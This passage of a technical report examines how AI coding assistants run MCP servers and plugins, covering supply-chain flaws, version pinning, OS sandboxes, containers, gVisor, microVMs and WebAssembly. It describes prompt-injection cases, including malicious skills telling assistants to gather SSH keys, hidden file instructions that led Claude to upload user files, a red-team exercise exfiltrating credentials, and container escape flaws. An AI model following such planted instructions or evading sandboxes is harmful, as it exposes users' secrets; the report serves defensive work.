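| GitHub Copilot | None released |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, because Google is retiring it |

A marketplace can do only part of this work. AIR points out that one could accept plugins only from hosts that forbid hash-like branch names, which in practice means GitHub. This would exclude other hosts that the assistants support, and it wouldn't protect Gemini CLI. Until a company can update its assistant, it can compare the installed files with the reviewed ones itself and turn off automatic plugin updates.

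AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That seems too strong, since postmark-mcp had reached users through the supply chain a year earlier, although through a malicious release rather than a flaw in the assistants. The more useful lesson is that four companies built the same control and none tested whether it refused the wrong code. An employer that relies on pins should run that test on its own assistants.

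### Cloned skills that turned malicious

In August 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs described criminals who used the same delay as AIR's experiment. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the attackers copied skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and gave the copies very similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had gained installs, the attackers added instructions for the assistant to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, database logins and other secrets and send them out.

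One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that this is the number of downloads, not victims. One person can install a skill many times, and some installs presumably date from when the skills were still clean. Zenity couldn't say how many people the attackers robbed.

Pinning would have protected users who installed the clean version and stayed on it, but anyone who installed the skill after the change would have pinned the malicious version. For those later users, the better check was whether the publisher had made the original skill. The install count misled them because it included installs of the clean version. A marketplace could show a separate count for each version, along with the date of the last change.

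Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers were keeping for later. An empty package will pass any scan, so a registry should treat the first real content under such a name as a new submission, and an employer shouldn't approve the name until the package has content. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but copies already on users' machines remained.

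### Security fixes that arrive late

A pin blocks good updates along with bad ones. *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary* (2026) reports that Backslash Security found twelve security-related fixes in seven weeks of Codex command-line releases, from version 0.128.0 to 0.141.0. A team that had stayed on version 0.135.0 would have missed any fixes released later. Codex is an assistant, not a third-party tool, but a pinned MCP server goes out of date in the same way. A company that froze its version of Claude Code to be careful would also have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw, which let attackers get around its plugin pins.

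Automatic updates deliver fixes within hours, but they would have delivered the malicious version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp just as quickly. Trent recommends verifying pins cryptographically and turning off automatic updates wherever that verification is incomplete. This is sensible, but someone then has to update the pins.

An organisation can do this with a review path for updates that is shorter than the one for new tools.

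1. Software watches for new releases and security notices for every pinned tool and its dependencies.
2. A reviewer reads the differences from the approved version, looking first for new web addresses, new dependencies, new access to credentials and changed descriptions.
3. The scans and test runs start again on the complete new version, since a small change can activate code that was already there.
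4. A few machines without valuable credentials use the new version first.
5. The reviewer records the new hash, and the other machines update.

Reviewers should check urgent fixes first. Delaying routine releases by several days can be useful, because other people may discover a malicious version in that time. Delay is a poor choice when attackers are already using the flaw that a release repairs. But an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so someone needs to read the changes in urgent releases too.

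Reviewing updates for 40 pinned tools would take one person nearly seven hours a week if each tool had a new release every two weeks and reading the changes took 20 minutes per release. A company that can't spare the time would do better to approve fewer tools than to approve updates without reading the changes.

Users of remote servers can't choose which version they run. When the developer installs an update, every customer gets it immediately, whether it fixes a flaw or introduces one. If the server's code is public, a company can run a pinned copy on its own machines, but it then has to apply security fixes itself and contain the program in case the review missed something.

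## Running a tool as a separate process

An assistant's application normally starts a local MCP server as a separate process, a running program with its own memory. This protects the assistant if the server crashes, but it does little to protect the user from the server unless the operating system is also configured to restrict what the process can do.

### What an ordinary process can reach

Suppose a currency-conversion server has a bug that makes it run out of memory and crash. The connection closes and the tool stops working, but the conversation continues, and the application can restart the server. If the same code had run inside the application, the crash could have stopped the assistant too. Because the server has its own memory, it also can't ordinarily read the conversation from the application's memory, so it receives only the messages the application sends it.

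Files have no such protection. When a program opens a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks which user account the program runs under. A local server normally runs under the user's account, so it can read the user's files and contact any internet address, like any other program the user starts.

### Accounts, file rules and system-call filters

An operating system can restrict a process without a container. For example, it can run the tool under a separate user account that cannot open the user's private files. Setting up the account usually takes administrator rights, and someone then has to grant it access to the files the tool needs. Microsoft is building a version of this into Windows. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a system that applies a developer's restrictions to an agent.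 MXC's "session isolation" gives the agent its own account, separated from the user's desktop and clipboard, and Windows attributes everything the agent does to that account.

File rules are more precise. They limit which folders a process can read or write, even if its account has access to others. On Linux, a feature called Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to everything outside a list of folders. If the program does this just before starting a tool, the tool inherits the restriction.

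A system-call filter limits the requests a program can make to the kernel, such as opening a file or a network connection. Linux's filter, seccomp, can refuse a whole type of request. It can't check file paths, so it can't block access to just the user's SSH folder. Developers therefore usually combine it with file-access rules.

| System | Mechanism | How it restricts a process | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
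| macOS | Seatbelt | Checks what the process does against a profile of permitted actions | Claude Code, Codex, Copilot |
| Linux | bubblewrap | Starts the process with a limited view of the disk and, if required, no network | Claude Code, Copilot |
| Linux | Landlock and seccomp | Limits folders and types of system call | Codex |
| Windows | Restricted tokens, separate accounts and a firewall | Limits where the process can write and whether it can connect | Codex |
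| Windows | AppContainer or BaseContainer, through MXC | Grants only the access in a policy | Copilot |

The Codex entry for Linux comes from *Platform sandboxing details*, which dates from October 2025. All of these mechanisms also limit any programs the tool starts, so a server can't escape the limits just by launching another program.

### How OpenAI built a sandbox on Windows

Until OpenAI built its own sandbox, people using Codex on Windows had to approve nearly every command or let it run everything without restriction. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains why no existing Windows mechanism was suitable. AppContainer is for applications whose exact needs are known in advance, while a coding assistant may run almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that doesn't contain the user's files and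 tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it. Windows can also mark a process as "low integrity" so that it can't write to ordinary files. For Codex to edit the user's project under this restriction, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as low integrity too, and then any low-integrity program could have changed it.

The objection to AppContainer is weaker for a single MCP server. A weather server's author, for example, knows in advance that it needs access to one web address and none of the user's files. Sandboxing one tool should be considerably easier than sandboxing an assistant that keeps writing new commands.

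OpenAI's first prototype restricted file writes by creating a special identity for the sandbox. Windows allowed a sandboxed command to change a file only if both the user and this identity had permission to write to it. The identity had permission only for the current project and any other folders the user had configured, except for a few protected subfolders. This worked well and didn't need administrator rights.

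The prototype's network restriction was much weaker. The prototype set environment variables that directed traffic to a dead address, and many developer tools obey them. But a program can ignore them and open a connection itself, so Wiesen calls the restriction "advisory". In the Model Context Protocol's guide, the user passes a list of folders to the file server. This list has the same weakness, because only the server's own code enforces it.

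The final version runs commands under one of two new local accounts, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. An administrator has to approve the setup, and the installer has to give the new accounts permission to read the user's files, because Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile folder. This design is much more complex, but a program running under the blocked account can no longer get online just by ignoring a variable.

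MXC should eventually save other developers this work. They write one policy, and MXC applies it through whichever mechanism they select. According to Origin, which describes MXC's source code, the default on Windows is AppContainer or BaseContainer. But MXC is not yet a dependable barrier. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a reference page on a personal website, quotes the project's README as saying that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The README also calls the default policies "overly permissive". On Linux and macOS, MXC had a network proxy that programs could ignore, much like the one in OpenAI's prototype.

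### Launching a server in Anthropic's sandbox runtime

Anthropic's sandbox runtime is an open-source package, still in beta, that can restrict any process on macOS or Linux, including an MCP server. The company introduced it in October 2025 and uses it to sandbox Claude Code's shell commands. Anthropic documents how to run a whole program inside it, and the steps for a local MCP server are similar.

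1. The user installs the runtime. On Linux, it also needs bubblewrap, the search tool ripgrep and socat, which relays network traffic.
2. The user writes a settings file listing the folders the server can write to and the domains it can contact.
3. In the assistant's configuration, the user puts the runtime's command, srt, in front of the server's usual launch command.
4. The runtime starts the server under Seatbelt or bubblewrap, and the server's permitted traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox.

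An employer can combine this with Claude Code's allow-list by approving only a launch command that begins with srt and specifies a settings file that users can't edit. The server would then load only inside the sandbox.

Unless the user permits more, the runtime allows writing only to a few paths for its own use. Reading is much less restricted. In Claude Code's shell sandbox, a command can by default read the whole computer apart from certain denied folders. This keeps programs working, since they load libraries and settings from all over a disk, but it also leaves most private files readable.

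Conflicts between rules are also handled differently for writing and reading. If one rule permits writing to a folder and another forbids it, the runtime blocks the write. For reading, Claude Code applies the rule with the narrower path, so a user can block the whole home directory and still let commands read one project inside it.

The sandboxed process has no direct route to the internet. On Linux, it runs in its own network namespace with no outside connection, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Environment variables direct the program to the proxy, which checks the requested domain against a list of permitted domains. OpenAI's prototype also used environment variables, but in this sandbox a program that ignores them can't connect at all.

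Allowing network access only through a proxy stops some legitimate tools from working. Most database drivers ignore proxy environment variables, so a server that queries a company database may fail in the sandbox even if the database's address is on the allowlist. The user then has to find a driver that supports the proxy or run the server without the sandbox.

### What the defaults leave open

Unless the user adds rules, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read the SSH folder, cloud login files and any keys in its environment variables, because Anthropic doesn't supply a list of credentials to block. Only the network restriction prevents the command from sending them out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both types of restriction, because a process with open network access can send out SSH keys, and one that can write anywhere can get around the network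 limits. Someone who wraps an MCP server in the runtime should therefore deny the server access to the home directory and allow only the folders it uses.

The runtime always blocks some writes, such as those to shell startup files and the file that lists a project's MCP servers. If a process could edit that list, it could add a server that starts outside the sandbox next time. The runtime checks each write as it happens on macOS, but on Linux it identifies what to protect only at launch, so it doesn't cover a code repository that the process downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review such files after an unattended run.

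If the settings file is missing from its usual place, the runtime still starts, but with no network access and very few writable paths. That is a safe way to fail, but a successful start doesn't prove that the user's own rules have loaded.

### Fewer permission prompts

Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The reduction matters because users approved about 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

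The 84% figure shows that the sandbox is convenient, but it doesn't show that the sandbox is secure, because Anthropic could have reduced prompts by the same amount without a sandbox by approving more commands automatically. A better test of security would run the same attacks with and without the sandbox and count how many succeed, but Anthropic's articles don't report one. When the company introduced the sandbox, it wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Its current documentation is more careful and says that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary".

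An internal exercise in February 2026 shows what a sandbox would have to stop. A researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included a request to read a cloud credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic concludes that only file and network restrictions can help, because the instruction comes from the user and doesn't look suspicious to the model. With Claude Code's default read access, only the network restriction could stop the theft. But Claude Code ordinarily asks the user about an unfamiliar domain, and a user who has just pasted in the prompt may well approve it. An administrator can prevent this by configuring Claude Code to refuse unlisted domains without asking.

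### Which assistants sandbox local servers

| Assistant | Default setting | Local MCP servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Sandbox off | Stay outside it when it is on |
| Codex | Sandbox on for commands | Stay outside it |
| Copilot CLI | Sandbox off | Run inside it when it is on, unless the user changes this |
| VS Code | Server sandbox off | User turns it on for each server, on macOS and Linux only |
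| Claude Desktop and Cowork | Cowork runs code in a virtual machine | Run directly on the user's machine |

None of these assistants sandboxes local MCP servers by default. Claude Code's sandbox, which the user has to turn on, covers only shell commands and the programs they start, though a user could easily assume that it covers every tool. To include MCP servers, the user has to run all of Claude Code in the runtime, a container or a virtual machine, or wrap each server separately. But according to Docker's *MCP gateway*, local servers run on the host machine even when the assistant is inside a Docker sandbox.

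Codex has the strongest default for commands. Its standard permissions mode automatically sandboxes them, so they can read almost any file but can write only to the project and have no internet access. For MCP tools, Codex relies on approvals instead. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, calls to a tool always need approval if its developer has labeled it destructive. This helps only if the developer labels it honestly.

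Copilot's command-line version comes closest to sandboxing servers by default. When the sandbox launched in June, GitHub (2026) described it as a sandbox for shell commands, but turning it on now also sandboxes local MCP servers, according to *Configuring local sandbox settings*. Sandboxed tools can't read most of the home directory (*Using local sandboxing*), but they can contact any internet address by default. Copilot therefore restricts file access more than Claude Code does, and network access less. GitHub also lets sandboxed commands read the settings of developer tools, including login tokens for package registries. Unless the user changes these defaults, a malicious install script could read such a token and send it anywhere.

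According to Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code*, users can sandbox a single server and specify which folders and domains it can access, which suits a tool with narrow needs. But VS Code then automatically approves all of that server's tool calls. The sandbox protects the user's machine, but not the online accounts the server can use. For example, a sandboxed server that manages a customer database through a permitted domain can still delete customer records, now without prompting the user first.

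### Permitted domains that carry data out

The network restriction in Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, worked as designed but still let data out. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so its proxy permitted that domain. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to the same service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was a permitted domain.

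Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying the session's own token. Cowork used a virtual machine, but the same problem affects any sandbox that filters by domain. Permitting github.com, for example, lets a tool upload stolen files as well as download code. An allow-list should therefore contain as few domains as possible, and whoever approves a domain should consider everything an attacker could do there with their own account.

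By default, the runtime's proxy relies on the domain name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to name a permitted domain while reaching a different one. Companies that need more protection can substitute a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

The runtime has also had a more basic fault. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records that when the user permitted no domains, the strictest setting, the runtime didn't properly enforce the network restriction, so code could still get online. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. Users can test for such faults by running a harmless program in the sandbox that tries to contact an unlisted address and write to a forbidden folder.

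### Broad file rules and ways around the sandbox

Users often loosen file rules when a tool stops working. If they let a server write to a folder of programs that other applications run, the server can replace one of those programs, and the replacement later runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. Access to certain local services is just as risky. For example, a process that can contact Docker's control socket can in effect take over the host machine. Granting access to one specific folder or domain is much safer than exempting a tool from the sandbox.

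Assistants are also designed to let some commands run outside their sandboxes. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude can ask to run it outside, which normally prompts the user unless an earlier rule already allows that command. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviors. Copilot's command-line version also offers retries outside the sandbox, and a command that the user approves this way may get real credentials instead of the placeholders it had inside. In the Copilot app, a sandboxed command fails rather than running without a sandbox if the operating system can't enforce the policy.

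A restriction also has to be in place before any untrusted code runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a command that ran at startup, before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has answered.

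### Desktop extensions without a sandbox

Anthropic chose not to sandbox the local servers in its desktop products, including those that users install as desktop extensions. Cowork originally ran these servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were harder to audit there, updates to the virtual machine broke software they depended on, and some needed to reach programs on the user's machine, such as databases. Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to permit.

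These practical problems don't justify giving every server full access. A server that needs a local database could run outside the virtual machine while a weather server stayed inside. MCP servers also differ from ordinary software because a model decides what they do, and text planted in a web page can influence the model. Even a server with no malicious code is therefore riskier than an ordinary program with the same full access to the user's files.

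Anthropic's reasoning about Cowork also supports using a sandbox. The company put Cowork's code in a virtual machine because it didn't expect office workers to judge whether a shell command was safe. These workers are no better able to judge a stranger's MCP server, and many have no administrator to do it for them.

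## Running a tool in a container or virtual machine

A process that runs under the user's account can reach whatever the user can, unless someone restricts it. A container is a group of processes with its own files, network and process list, and it can reach the user's files only if someone shares them with it. All the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which puts another barrier between a malicious tool and the host.

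### What Docker does before a server starts

To run a weather server in Docker, the best-known container software, the user needs an image, a package that holds the server and the libraries it depends on. The user then replaces the server's launch command in the assistant's settings with a Docker command, as shown in Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* (2025). The assistant still exchanges messages with the server over standard input and output, so neither program has to be rewritten.

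Docker sets up the container in several steps.

1. It creates namespaces, which are separate views of parts of the system. The server sees its own processes and network connections and can't see the assistant or the user's other programs.
2. It builds a file system from the image and adds an empty layer that the server can write to. Docker deletes this layer when it removes the container.
3. It puts the server in a control group, which lets the kernel cap its memory and processor time. Docker sets no such caps unless the user asks for them.
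4. It drops many of the special powers that Linux gives administrators, and applies a system-call filter.
5. It adds any folders, environment variables and network connections that the user has chosen.

*Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) reports that writing to a container's own layer was only 11–15% as fast as writing to a mounted volume. A tool that saves a lot of data should therefore write it to a mounted volume. On Macs and Windows PCs, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, and the paper reports that they took 2.69 times as long to start as on native Linux.

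If the weather server searches for SSH keys, it finds the container's home folder, which has none. *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure*, from the security company TrendAI, describes a similar demonstration with Playwright MCP, a server that controls a web browser. Researchers asked the server for a system file that lists user accounts, and it returned the container's copy. Without the container, they could have requested the host's files in the same way.

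### Settings that undo the isolation

Tools often fail in a container because something they need is missing, and users then grant more access than the tools require. The table lists some common choices and safer alternatives, most of which TrendAI recommends.

| Setting | What it gives the tool | Safer choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mounting the home folder | Documents, SSH keys and saved logins | Mount one folder, read-only if possible |
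| Mounting Docker's control socket | Control of Docker and, in effect, of the host | Never mount it |
| Sharing the host's network | Services meant only for programs on that machine | Give the container its own network |
| Passing in many secrets | Every account that those secrets open | Pass one short-lived token limited to the task |
| Leaving outgoing connections open | A way to send out anything it can read | Permit only the addresses it needs |
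| Running as root, the administrator account | More power to exploit a flaw in the container | Use an account with few rights |

Docker allows outgoing connections by default, so the user has to restrict them. Many server developers also don't specify which account the container should run under. TrendAI examined 22,000 code repositories related to MCP, of which 5,414 included a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building an image. Only 1,276 of these set an account with few rights, and 96 explicitly set root. The other 4,042 used the default account of the image they were built on, which is commonly root. A user can choose a different account when starting the container, but has to know to do so.

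Secrets such as API keys are harder to restrict because many tools need one. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that containers inherit no credentials or environment variables from the host. The user can still give the weather server its own API key, and a malicious server could steal that key but not the others. A container, like any sandbox on the user's machine, can't limit what somebody does with a key online.

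Some servers have a read-only mode, but TrendAI found that developers had not always implemented it properly. Some servers relied on the model to obey a tool description, and others used filters that an attacker could bypass. A read-only mount is more dependable because the kernel enforces it. Docker suggests mounting files as read-only automatically when a developer labels a tool as read-only. If the label were false, the tool would then fail when it tried to change those files, instead of changing them without a confirmation prompt.

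### AgentBound and its manifests

Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound to make these settings easier to choose. Each MCP server gets a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access the server needs. A program called AgentBox then starts the server in a Docker container that allows only that access.

A manifest lists general categories of access, such as reading files or making outgoing connections, based on the permission systems of Android and macOS. The user narrows these categories when the server starts, for example by approving one project folder and one documentation website. AgentBox mounts that folder, passes in only the approved environment variables and sets the container's firewall to block all other addresses. If the assistant requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBox stops.

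In one study, language models wrote manifests listing the access that each of 296 popular servers needs, based on the servers' code and documentation. One model wrote five drafts for each server, and a stronger model merged them. Of the merged manifests, 83% listed outgoing network access, 80% environment variables, 74% reading files and 49% writing files. Few servers needed anything else, so a container that controls these four kinds of access well would suit most servers.

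To check the manifests, Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. About three-quarters of the developers didn't reply, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 had not decided. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on 17 acceptances among the 21 developers who reached a decision, and those who replied may have been unusually attentive.

Two of the researchers, both with long experience in software, also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. Each spent 8 hours on 24 servers, or about 20 minutes per server. The automatic manifests matched theirs exactly for 28 of the 48. Of the 29 differences, 23 were missing permissions, which would break a tool rather than expose the user. The other six gave a server access it didn't need. At that rate, a company with 40 tools would need about 13 hours to write the manifests by hand, and less if its staff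 only corrected automatic drafts.

AgentBound is designed for developers to ship their servers with manifests that declare what access each server needs. A malicious developer could declare that a weather server needs to read files, and a user who approved access to the home folder would expose the SSH keys stored there. Someone other than the developer therefore has to check that the requested access makes sense.

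### Stealing an SSH key in three settings

To test the containers, Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that tried to steal an SSH key. They ran it in three settings.

- With no restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out.
- With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it anywhere.
- With file access blocked too, it couldn't read the key at all.

Blocking a server from reading the file that contains a key protects the key better than blocking the server's network access. A server that can read the key but has no network access can still put the key in a tool's result, and the assistant might then pass it to another tool that does have network access.

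The researchers then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections.

| Attack | Servers | Stopped? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching to a different web address | 2 | Yes | The new address wasn't permitted |
| Poisoned descriptions, a rug pull and an injected prompt, all aimed at files or other system resources | 4 | Yes | The manifests didn't permit that access |
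| Misuse of file or shell access | 2 | Yes | The container limited both |
| Several attacks combined | 1 | In part | It stopped only those that needed forbidden access |
| Puppet attack on cryptocurrency transfers | 1 | No | The transfers went through a permitted service |
| Database commands hidden in ordinary input | 1 | No | The server needed the database |
| Prompts that affected only the model | 2 | No | They used no files or connections outside the rules |
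| Flaw in the server's own logic | 1 | No | It didn't involve system resources |

Bühler and colleagues count nine attacks as stopped, including the combined one. Their table shows that AgentBox stopped attacks that needed access outside the manifest and missed those that misused permitted access or worked only on the model. The puppet attack, for example, came from a time server whose description contained instructions for the assistant to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server. The time server itself did nothing forbidden.

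These tests favour AgentBound somewhat. The manifests for four of the servers came from the original, harmless versions, and the researchers wrote the other ten by hand during testing. An attacker who supplied the manifest would have requested more permissions. AgentBox also isolates only MCP servers. If a poisoned description leads an assistant to read a private file with its built-in file tool, the attack may succeed because that tool runs outside the container.

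AgentBox's network controls leave two further gaps. It installs a server's package inside the container before it blocks unlisted addresses, so a malicious install script could send out anything the container already holds. Building the image in advance, on a machine without secrets, would avoid this. AgentBox also converts each permitted domain name to an IP address when the server starts. Many websites can share an IP address, so the rule may also allow connections to sites the user did not approve.

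The containers slow the servers only slightly. In the researchers' tests on a Mac and a Debian Linux machine, they added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to a server's startup. After that, reading a file or fetching a web page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Debian. A user who waits several seconds for the model to answer won't notice either delay. The startup figures exclude the time to download and install packages, so the first start takes longer.

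### The kernel that containers share

AgentBound's protection depends on Docker and the Linux kernel having no exploitable flaws. When a program in a container opens a file or a network connection, it makes a system call to the same kernel as the host. A flaw in that kernel, or in the software that sets up the container, can let the program escape the container.

On 5 November 2025, a maintainer of runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers, announced three serious flaws on the oss-sec mailing list. All three could let an attacker break out of a container completely. Linux presents some kernel settings as files, and runc normally stops a container from writing to the dangerous ones. According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), an attacker could get around this with unusual mount settings, including some in a Dockerfile.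 So even building an image from a stranger's Dockerfile was a risk. According to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025), one of the flaws existed because a 2019 fix was incomplete.

The kernel has had similar flaws in 2026. In *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an employee of the software company Red Hat tried to break out of a container through a kernel flaw announced that spring, and concluded that default controls probably wouldn't stop the attack. In July, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) described another kernel flaw that could let a user inside a container become an administrator of the host. Red Hat had fixed all its affected products by 14 July. On 27 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are using, according to Smith's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* (2026).

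A fixed kernel takes effect only after the machine restarts, so OSG (2026), which supports research computing, told administrators to update and reboot. It suggested that those who couldn't do so immediately consider turning off user namespaces for ordinary accounts. That closes one route to the flaw, but many sandboxes that work without administrator rights depend on user namespaces, so an administrator should check afterwards that tools are still running in their sandboxes.

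Settings and software choices also affect who is exposed. Docker's *CVE-2026-41579* covers a runc flaw that could let a malicious image delete certain files on the host or create links there. Docker's users were safe because Docker places a read-only layer over the part of the image that the attack needed. Podman and containerd, two other container systems, did not add this layer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46680* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in how containerd handled accounts. It could let a crafted image run as root even if the administrator had forbidden it, so administrators who had set that rule correctly still needed the update.

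### gVisor: a second kernel in software

gVisor, from Google, puts a program called the Sentry between a container and the host's kernel. The Sentry does much of a kernel's work itself, including managing memory and files. If the weather server asks for its own process number, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and replies without contacting the host's kernel at all, as gVisor's security guide explains. For other requests the Sentry does make calls to the host, but it makes them on its own account and never simply passes on the server's calls.

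An attacker would first have to take over the Sentry, which itself runs under tight restrictions. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), which compares five sandbox products, reports that the Sentry's filter permitted 84 kinds of system call. Daytona, the product that used ordinary containers, ran without a filter, although Docker normally applies one.

This slows programs' access to files and the network. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that runs its AI agents under gVisor. Opening a network connection took about 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence was about 20–40% slower. The slower reads hardly mattered there because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model, but they would matter more for a tool that searches thousands of files. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*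 (2025) also points out that some programs don't work under gVisor because it can't imitate every system call.

### Lightweight virtual machines

A tool in a virtual machine makes its system calls to that machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel. To reach the host, an attacker who has taken over the guest kernel must also find a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware, or in the part of the host's kernel that supports it. Lightweight virtual machines, often called microVMs, simulate only a few devices, so they start faster and have less code to attack. Firecracker creates microVMs, and Kata Containers runs each container in its own lightweight virtual machine.

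Companies that host AI agents rely heavily on microVMs. *Tide* (2026) explains that one host machine serves agents from many customers, who need a stronger barrier between them than a shared kernel. On these platforms, the same microVM holds the agent's control program, its files and the tools it starts. The microVM therefore protects other customers from a malicious tool but does much less for the customer who installed it, who still needs a separate microVM, container or restricted process for the tool.

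Reported startup times for Firecracker vary a lot. *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts them in the low hundreds of milliseconds, while *Nanvix* (2026) measured a median of 1,055 milliseconds for a first start, compared with 161 for gVisor. The two Firecracker measurements probably covered different amounts of work. A one-second start is acceptable for a weather server that starts once a day, but a coding assistant that started a new virtual machine for every short command would become noticeably slower.

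Compatibility can be a bigger obstacle than speed. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tasks in five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers ran the comparison, so its score deserves some caution.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison also shows how much microVM products differ. They checked whether code inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that attackers have used to gain extra rights. The code reached 7 in e2b, which uses Firecracker, and 11 and 12 in two other microVM products. It reached 11 in the ordinary container and 5 in gVisor. A microVM can still isolate code better than a container with a similar count, because the code may reach the features only in the guest's own kernel. But the differences show that a product's settings affect what an attacker can try first. Arrakis,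 the product with 12 reachable features, also gave its guests access to the host's virtualisation system, which few tools would need.

Products also update at very different speeds. By May 2026, e2b's self-hosted version had used the same release of Firecracker by default for 399 days, and Arrakis had not updated its own virtual machine software since February 2025. A company that chose either one for its stronger barrier could still have been running a version with known flaws.

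### Escapes from virtual machines

PwnEscape, a Linux kernel flaw reported in October 2026, could let a program inside a virtual machine take over the host. It affected hosts that use KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Guyot (2026) reports in *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* that some hosting companies began restarting their servers while the Linux distribution Debian released fixes. Firecracker also runs on KVM, so its users have to keep the host's kernel up to date, just as container users do.

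A tool can also reach the host through shared folders. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in virtual machines and gives them access to chosen folders on the host. In versions for the Mac, a flaw in the sharing software let code inside the machine read or change host files outside the shared folder. A second flaw gave access to services on the host that the user hadn't shared. CESNET's *Docker opravuje kritickou a vysoce závažnou zranitelnost v produktu Docker Sandboxes*, a notice from a Czech research-network association, reports that Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0. Neither attack required breaking the guest kernel's separation from the host, because the sharing software already connected the two. A weather tool needs no shared folder, so its user could have avoided the file flaw by sharing nothing.

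Credentials can stay outside the virtual machine. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent's virtual machine holds only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request to an approved service, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key, and it removes the key from any reply. Malicious code that copies everything in the virtual machine gets the placeholder instead of the key, although it can still use the approved service while it runs.

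### WebAssembly

A WebAssembly program contains instructions for an imaginary processor, and a program called a runtime carries them out. The WebAssembly program can't make system calls. It can only call functions that the runtime provides, such as those of the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set for files, clocks and other resources. If the runtime gives a weather tool no function for opening files, the tool can't read the SSH key unless an attacker exploits a flaw in the runtime.

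SandScope, a testing tool that Tan and colleagues built, uses WASI to grant a server one data folder and chosen environment variables, with network access denied or controlled by default. But many MCP servers can't run this way. Developers typically produce WebAssembly from languages such as Rust, C or Go, while about 93% of MCP servers use JavaScript or Python, according to a study that Bühler and colleagues cite. A developer would have to rewrite such a server or package a JavaScript or Python interpreter with it.

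*Roadrunner* (2025) shows that WebAssembly programs start faster than containers but slow down when they use WASI to reach the host. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) tested both on an application for mobile-phone networks. Compared with running the program directly, WebAssembly needed 29% more processing and 3.28 times the memory, while a container needed 65% more processing and 2.93 times the memory. The differences would probably be smaller for an MCP server that mostly waits for a web service.

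Some WebAssembly runtimes are also worse than Docker at limiting resource use, according to *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025). A malicious tool that can't read any files might still use up enough memory or processor time to make the computer unusable.

The table gathers the costs, which come from different machines and programs and so give only a rough idea of scale.

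| Arrangement | What stands between the tool and the host's kernel | Startup | Other costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container | The kernel's own checks and a system-call filter | 89–433 ms extra | Under 1 ms per operation |
| gVisor | The Sentry | About 161 ms | File reads 20–40% slower; some programs fail |
| MicroVM | A guest kernel and simulated hardware | Low hundreds of ms to about 1,055 ms | More memory; some tasks fail |
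| WebAssembly | A runtime and the functions it offers | Faster than a container | 29% more processing in one test; most servers need changes |

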